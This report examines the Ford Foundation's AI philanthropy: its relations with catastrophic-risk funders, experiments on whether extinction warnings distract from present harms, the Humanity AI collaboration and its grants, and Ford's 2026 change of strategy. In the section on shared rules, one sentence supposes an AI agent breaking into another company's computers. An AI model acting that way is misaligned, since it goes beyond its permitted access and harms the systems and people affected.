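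Six days after the pause letter, Ford's president and a venture capitalist published *AI changes everything. We need new guardrails to survive it. And soon* (Walker and Taneja, 2023). They warned of racism, unjust arrests and lost jobs, and asked for openness about training data, independent audits, retraining for workers and a government-wide regulatory effort. They also praised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for urging the industry to avoid a reckless race. The article does not mention extinction or a pause, despite the word "survive" in its title.

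On November 1, 2023, ten foundations announced a joint effort on AI together with Vice President Kamala Harris, who was in Britain for a summit on AI safety. They were the Ford, Packard, MacArthur, Heising-Simons, Kapor and Mozilla foundations, Democracy Fund, Omidyar Network, Open Society and the Wallace Global Fund. Open Philanthropy was not among them. The foundations adopted five priorities that Harris had named: democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, workers, accountability for AI companies, and international rules.

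The ten foundations' total was more than $200 million, but some of it was probably not new money. According to the Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*, they were "collectively contributing" it. Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* says they "collectively have $200 million invested", which sounds more like a count of existing commitments. Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* reported that members had already begun making grants. Ford's announcement gives no period for the spending and no separate figure for Ford, so its share is unknown.

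Walker used the occasion to credit Ford-supported organizations that "center equity and justice in technology policy." The announcement's list of dangers includes threats to national and international security, a category broad enough to cover some of what risk-focused funders fear. In Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*, one of its senior vice presidents wrote more directly of steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms."

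Ford's investments suggest that it does not see the funders focused on catastrophic risk as opponents. By May 2024 it had bought shares in Anthropic, along with Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation. Moskovitz had been an early investor in the company. In an opinion article for the Observer (2024), leaders of Ford and Omidyar Network praised Anthropic for its commitment to safety, for guarding against implicit bias, and for drawing on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights to train its model. They did not say how much the shares cost. The purchase gave Ford a financial interest in a company that its grantees are meant to hold to account, a conflict similar to the one critics had seen in Open Philanthropy's ties a few months earlier.

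Ford most likely sees catastrophic risk as outside its remit. Nothing in its papers suggests that it thinks the danger isn't real.

### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Some of Ford's grantees have been much blunter. After AI executives and scientists signed a short statement about the risk of extinction in May 2023, Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called it "self-serving hype". Baker told Popular Science (*Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*) that such talk distracts the public and regulators from concrete harms. Alex Hanna of DAIR and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American that the real threats from AI are wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography, and that human extinction is an imaginary one.

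In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about existential risks, all about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or all about AI's benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

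| Experiment | Participants | Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate risks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability up 0.18 on a 5-point scale |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Impact down 0.42 and likelihood up 0.36 on 10-point scales |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | No significant change after correction |

The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on the 5-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than existential ones. Only the fall in perceived impact in May supports the critics. It narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every statement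 instead of one chosen at random.

The experiments are good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias. They are weaker evidence against the version of the distraction claim that worried Raji, because the participants were members of the public, not lawmakers, and answered right after reading a single set of headlines. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress gives technology so little time that advocates may get only "one shot." If he is right, lawmakers could drop a subject that voters still care about. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, therefore goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false.

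The evidence on money is even weaker. Coefficient Giving's growth would harm Ford's grantees only if the money would otherwise have reached them, and there is little reason to think Moskovitz would have given it to civil rights groups. The ten foundations made their pledge when the argument about extinction was at its peak, but it is unclear how much of the money was new, so the timing is only limited evidence against such harm.

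Advocates focused on catastrophic risk also have a practical reason to discuss present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI and concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced sustained public mobilization. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern more.

### Shared rules and common causes

People focused on catastrophic risk usually answer the distraction claim by saying that both kinds of harm call for some of the same rules. The pause letter asked for audits, certification, watermarks, new regulators and liability for harm that AI causes. Walker and Taneja also wanted independent audits. The MacArthur Foundation, one of Ford's closest allies, makes auditing central to its strategy, *Technology in the Public Interest*, and is also exploring AI and national security. A duty to report serious incidents could reveal both a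 benefits system that rejects disabled applicants and an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers, and liability would give companies a reason to prevent such incidents.

The two sides' aims overlap, but less than their shared vocabulary suggests. An audit for discrimination needs records of how a system has treated people, usually after an employer or agency has begun to use it. A test of whether a model can help to make a weapon has to come before release and needs different experts. A law could require one without the other, so the two sides would still compete over its contents. They disagree more openly about licensing. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI, published a joint letter proposing three US policies to address present and future harms. The letter's title included licensing, which Raji had warned would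 entrench the largest companies.

The two sides agreed more easily in 2025, when Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. AI Now and the Center for Democracy and Technology opposed the plan, as did the Future of Life Institute. Civil rights groups wanted to keep state protections against automated discrimination, while risk-focused groups wanted states to be free to regulate the most advanced models. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. Many state attorneys general and Republican governors had also objected to it, so neither side can claim much of the credit for the result.

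The Future of Life Institute has moved closer to the language of Ford's grantees. In March 2026 it published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, in which what it calls a broad coalition objects to companies replacing people in more and more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. The institute has also kept its older demand for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Its Statement on Superintelligence, from September 2025, makes that demand and has more than 134,000 signatures.

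## Joint AI funding and Ford's change of strategy, October 2025 to December 2026

On October 14, 2025, Ford and nine other foundations launched Humanity AI, a collaboration that makes joint grants on AI and the public good. A year later, Ford announced a new strategy for all its giving, centered on democracy. None of the strategy's seven funding areas has technology in its name, and the future of Ford's own technology program has become uncertain.

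### What the $500 million consists of

Humanity AI's founding members are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, along with Omidyar Network and Siegel Family Endowment. Six of them had joined the November 2023 pledge. Of the other four, Mellon and Doris Duke support the arts and Lumina supports higher education, which helps explain why Humanity AI covers subjects that Ford's technology program mostly did not cover. Its five areas are democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security. Omidyar Network and MacArthur chair the group, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025).

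Humanity AI's members pledged $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That averages $10 million a year for each member, but the launch announcements do not list individual shares, so Ford's share is unknown.

Much of this money will not be pooled. Members can meet the pledge with "aligned" grants, which each foundation chooses and pays for from its own budget. A member has to make grants in only one of the five areas, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025). A separate pooled fund makes grants in Humanity AI's name. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages the fund as fiscal sponsor, which means it gives the project a legal home and employs its small staff.

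Funders' own grants can be fairly loosely aligned with Humanity AI. The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists eight of its own grants in support of Humanity AI, including $2 million each for AI Now, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics. The London grant pays for a global forum on AI and social science, although Humanity AI says its purpose is to support work based in the United States. AI Now's $2 million, for work on national security, is four times its grant from the pooled fund.

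It is hard to tell how much of the $500 million is additional spending. The founders called it new investment, but their launch announcements don't show how much they were already spending on AI. A foundation could therefore count grants it would have made anyway, which was also the problem with the $200 million announced in 2023.

Even if all the money is new, the pledge is small compared with the spending of funders focused on catastrophic risk. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed about 70 percent as much as the ten foundations pledged over five years. Other large donors have concentrated on making AI useful. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and others announced $1 billion over 15 years for AI tools to help public defenders, parole officers and social workers. Humanity AI is more concerned with who decides whether and how institutions use such tools.

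Humanity AI comes closest to the concerns of risk-focused funders on security, but the overlap is small. MacArthur's examples of security issues are driverless cars and automated credit decisions, while Omidyar Network mentions AI security risks in sectors such as climate and energy. The launch announcement refers briefly to national security. Neither foundation mentions losing control of an advanced AI system.

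### The first pooled grants

The pooled fund made its first grants in May 2026, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | $500,000 | Policy research on AI's effects on labor, climate and government |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | $500,000 | Civil rights and civil liberties in legislation and regulation |
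| Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | $500,000 | Accountability and repair for digital and AI harms |
| Council on Foreign Relations | $500,000 | Policy analysis and public discussion of AI |
| DAIR Institute | $500,000 | Connecting community-driven researchers |
| Kinfolk Tech | $500,000 | Art and technology concerned with collective memory |
| Partnership on AI | $500,000 | Joint research by academics, civil society, industry and media |
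| Pulitzer Center | $500,000 | Help for journalists who report on AI |
| Student Defense | $500,000 | Guidance for colleges adopting AI, especially poorer ones |
| TechEquity | $500,000 | Holding the technology industry to account for its economic effects |
| Data & Society | $3 million | AI Civics, a project on how communities can direct the use of AI |

The ten grants of $500,000 and the $3 million for AI Civics add up to $8 million. Humanity AI set aside another $10 million for an open call, which brings the total to $18 million, or 3.6 percent of the five-year pledge. The announcement gives the number of grantees as 12, apparently because it includes the Digital Public Library of America, Data & Society's partner in AI Civics. The first phase of that project will bring people together in libraries around the country.

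The recipients disagree about a good deal, so the grants don't commit Humanity AI to one view of the industry. AI Now wants to break up the power of the companies that sit on Partnership on AI, and DAIR's researchers have little in common with the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank for the foreign policy establishment. According to Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?*, the common principle is that the communities most affected by AI should have the greatest say in shaping it, though this fits TechEquity better than it fits the Council.

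AI Now, CDT, DAIR, Partnership on AI and Data & Society had all already received direct grants from Ford, and together they account for $5 million of the $8 million, including the library partner's share of AI Civics. Choosing established groups was a quick and safe way to begin, but it did little to reduce their dependence on a few foundations, because Ford and MacArthur also belong to the pool.

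### The open call

Humanity AI (2026) announced an open call on September 10, with a deadline of October 21, inviting applicants who had not thought of themselves as having a role in shaping AI. Proposals had to concern education, labor and the economy, or the humanities, arts and culture. Humanity AI's other two areas, democracy and security, were not eligible on their own, so a civil rights group working on surveillance would have had to approach the subject through schools, workplaces or the arts.

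Projects also had to be community-led. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* defines this to mean that the people most affected by a technology set the goals, shape the approach and drive the work. Consulting them is not enough. A proposal could take any of three approaches:

- shaping the rules for AI, such as workers organizing for enforceable standards on its use at work
- building AI that a community controls, including datasets, audits and tests that cover people whom developers overlook
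- challenging AI that people feel others have imposed on them, such as surveillance of employees

The call excluded work that was mainly AI literacy, promotion of particular AI tools, or research without community action. The last exclusion would cover much of what Ford's research grantees do. The community test is sensible in principle but will be hard to apply, because a union can easily show that workers direct its project, while it is harder to say who speaks for a school district's students or for artists in general.

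When a project relies on AI models, Humanity AI gives priority to open-weight or open-source ones, which others can download and run on their own machines. It wants communities to shape and control the technology they use, and a school or union that rents access to a company's model has little control over changes to it. Many people who worry about catastrophic misuse are wary of open models because a developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it. Projects that use no AI are also eligible. Beth Goldberg, Humanity AI's executive director, hoped to learn what a better future looks like "with AI or without it."

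Grants can last up to three years and range from $75,000 to $1 million, so the $10 million could pay for between 10 and 133 projects. Humanity AI appears not to have announced any awards by early December 2026, about six weeks after the deadline.

### The end of BUILD

While Humanity AI was starting up, Ford was closing BUILD, the program of flexible five-year grants that had given Upturn and CDT their most secure funding. In November 2025, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *$2 Billion Later, Ford Scraps Its Institution-Building Program* reported that Ford would not offer another round after 2026.

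Darren Walker, then in his last week as president, gave two reasons. He wanted to leave his successor, Heather Gerken, free to decide what should follow. He also thought BUILD had achieved its purpose within the foundation. He said that when he became president in 2013, 20 percent of Ford's grants were for general operating support, and that by 2025 grantees could decide how to use 80 percent of the money. Program officers had resisted the change because they feared losing control over grantees, and the finance department had disliked five-year commitments.

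Independent evaluations of BUILD had been very favorable, which made its closure harder to understand. The National Employment Law Project received $12 million in its first BUILD grant, more than its annual budget. Rebecca Dixon, its president, used the money to add staff, including the organization's first human resources team. The organization's assets rose from less than $14 million in 2016 to more than $26 million in 2024. Other foundations contributed to that growth, but Ford's secure funding probably made it easier to attract their money.

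Critics objected mostly to how Ford ended BUILD. Pia Infante of the Trust Based Philanthropy Project, which had received a one-year grant funded partly by BUILD, heard the news by word of mouth. Root (2025), in *The Ford Foundation's BUILD initiative is over*, quoted a consultant who asked whom former grantees should now call. Amber Hamilton, who has led several nonprofits, said that other funders would see the uncertainty on a grantee's balance sheet and consider the grantee risky. Another consultant, Monique Curry-Mims, found it "baffling" that foundations change course easily but expect nonprofits not to.

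Most of these critics advise or represent nonprofits and did not hold full BUILD grants. Dixon, who did hold one, was not surprised by the closure, because Ford's staff had begun preparing her for it as soon as her first grant arrived. Current grantees also have a reason to keep quiet, since they may need Ford's money again. Ford promised to honor every existing agreement, including $130 million still to be paid in BUILD's last year, and offered transition help that could lead to a new or final grant. But grantees had to plan for 2027 without knowing what would replace the program.

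### A new president under political pressure

Gerken, a former dean of Yale Law School and an authority on constitutional and election law, took over on November 3, 2025. In an early statement, *The Urgent Work of Our Moment*, the foundation presented the defense of democracy as a return to the original purpose its trustees set out in 1950.

She arrived at a difficult time. During his 2021 campaign for the Senate, JD Vance, now vice president, had called Ford and similar foundations "cancers on American society" and complained that the public was subsidizing "the people who are destroying this country." The Trump administration has since accused Ford of stirring up political violence. Pollard (2026), in *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers*, reported for the Associated Press that the administration has also withheld money from nonprofits and threatened to investigate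 them.

Conservative complaints about Ford are much older than Vance's. Henry Ford II resigned from the board in 1976, frustrated that a fortune made in business was paying for attacks on capitalism, according to The Art of Association's *Heather Gerken is Flipping the Script at the Ford Foundation*. Walker also had critics on the left. Protesters came to the foundation's offices when he defended gradual reform of New York City's jails, and activists disliked that he joined conservative philanthropists in stating that funders should be free to support any lawful cause.

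Gerken has responded to the pressure by saying that Ford should not let itself be "buffeted." She told Pollard that protecting marginalized communities remained central to Ford's work, and noted that the foundation had defended free speech in the McCarthy era and paid for civil rights litigation in the 1960s. She had also doubled its immigration budget for 2026. She also insists that Ford is nonpartisan. Its $80 million for protecting the 2026 election results included money for a group led jointly by a former counsel to President Obama and an adviser to Republican presidential campaigns. This will not satisfy critics who object to Ford's support for racial justice and LGBTQ causes, which she does not intend to drop.

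The $80 million is nearly six times the annual technology budget Ford reported in 2021. It gives some idea of how much money Gerken can find for a subject she considers urgent.

### The strategy of October 2026

The Ford Foundation (2026) announced its new direction on October 22, less than two weeks before the midterm elections. Gerken argues that autocracy and inequality reinforce each other, and that Ford's other aims depend on working elections and the rule of law. She called the change "an evolution, not a revolution," but it is the largest since Walker reorganized the foundation around inequality in 2015.

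The seven funding areas, as listed by Lake (2026), in *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015*, are:

- racial justice
- gender equality
- safety and justice
- inclusive economies
- global cooperation
- democratic governance and the rule of law
- information as a public good

Ford will publish a strategy for each area in stages during 2027. From January its staff will work in three temporary units, which will manage existing grants and make new ones. Gerken rejected a pause in grantmaking, and Ford expects to give away about $700 million in 2027, perhaps more. Some programs will eventually close. Nicholas Turner, the executive vice president for programs, told Pollard that it was "too early to say" which of Ford's more than 2,300 grantees would lose their funding.

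### New rules for grants

In November 2026 Ford said that, in place of BUILD, at least half of its annual program grantmaking will go to general operating support lasting three to five years. Nonprofit Brief's *Ford Foundation Sets a 50% Floor for Multiyear General Operating Support* (2026) explains that both the length and the type of support matter to grantees, because a project grant can last for years and still leave an organization unable to pay its finance staff. If the program budget is close to the $700 million expected for 2027, half would be about $350 million, whereas BUILD's $2 billion averaged less than $200 million a year.

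The promise may not increase flexible funding. A Ford spokesperson told Root in December 2025 that over 80 percent of its grants were already flexible and multiyear, well above the new 50 percent minimum. The two figures may not be comparable, since the new rule requires at least three years and the older figure included other core support. Ford could also exceed its minimum. But the announcement gives no current figure under the new definition, so grantees can't tell whether the rule expands Ford's present practice or only protects part of it.

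The second commitment is more clearly an increase. From 2028 Ford will spend 5 percent of its program budget on institutional strengthening, such as better finances and management, which it describes as an eightfold rise in dedicated funding. On a budget of $700 million, that would be $35 million a year, compared with a little over $4 million at the present rate. Grantees of any size will be able to apply for help suited to their needs, whereas BUILD concentrated on organizations that Ford's staff selected. Some of the money will go to outside providers of legal, financial and digital security services, who will also help nonprofits that Ford does not fund.

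Under the new rules, smaller AI groups such as Data & Society, AI Now and DAIR could get general grants of three years or more, which would give them more security than the shorter grants they have had from Ford. Ford would first have to include them in its new strategy.

### Where AI might fit

Ford had a Technology and Society program as recently as May 2026, when Lori McGlinchey spoke as its director at the announcement of Humanity AI's first grants. Neither Turner nor Gerken mentioned the program in their remarks to Pollard about the new strategy. The only technology mentioned in the November announcement on grantmaking is digital security for nonprofits. On its home page that month, Ford promised everyone "a voice in shaping the rules and tools" for a better life, which could cover AI but is not a specific commitment.

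Information as a public good is the new area where the technology program fits most obviously. The program's *U.S. and International Strategy* had already called for the internet to be designed and governed as "a vital public good" with equal access and strong protection of rights. The new area seems to have a different emphasis. The former federal judge J. Michael Luttig, who admires the foundation's new strategy, describes the area as support for an information and media environment that strengthens democracy (Luttig (2026), in *The Ford Foundation and Its President Heather Gerken Answer America's Call*). That description would easily cover work on AI-made disinformation but not an audit of hiring software.

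Other parts of Ford's AI portfolio could move to other programs. Predictive policing fits under safety and justice, and the power of large AI companies fits under inclusive economies. Democratic governance covers civil rights and the rebuilding of damaged government institutions, which might include the technical teams that the Trump administration closed. Dividing the work this way would reflect how AI now affects almost everything Ford funds. But it could leave the foundation without a team that understands the technology, and grantees such as CDT, whose work crosses several areas, might not know whom to ask for money. Ford spent years persuading civil rights groups that they needed their own technical staff, and its program teams need them for the same reasons.

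Ford can keep funding AI through Humanity AI whatever it decides about the program. Humanity AI still listed Ford as a founding partner in September 2026, and its five-year pledge extends to 2030. But the pooled fund's $500,000 grants are far smaller than the multiyear support Ford has given its largest AI grantees. Upturn's current grant from Ford ends during the transition year, and CDT's ends soon after.
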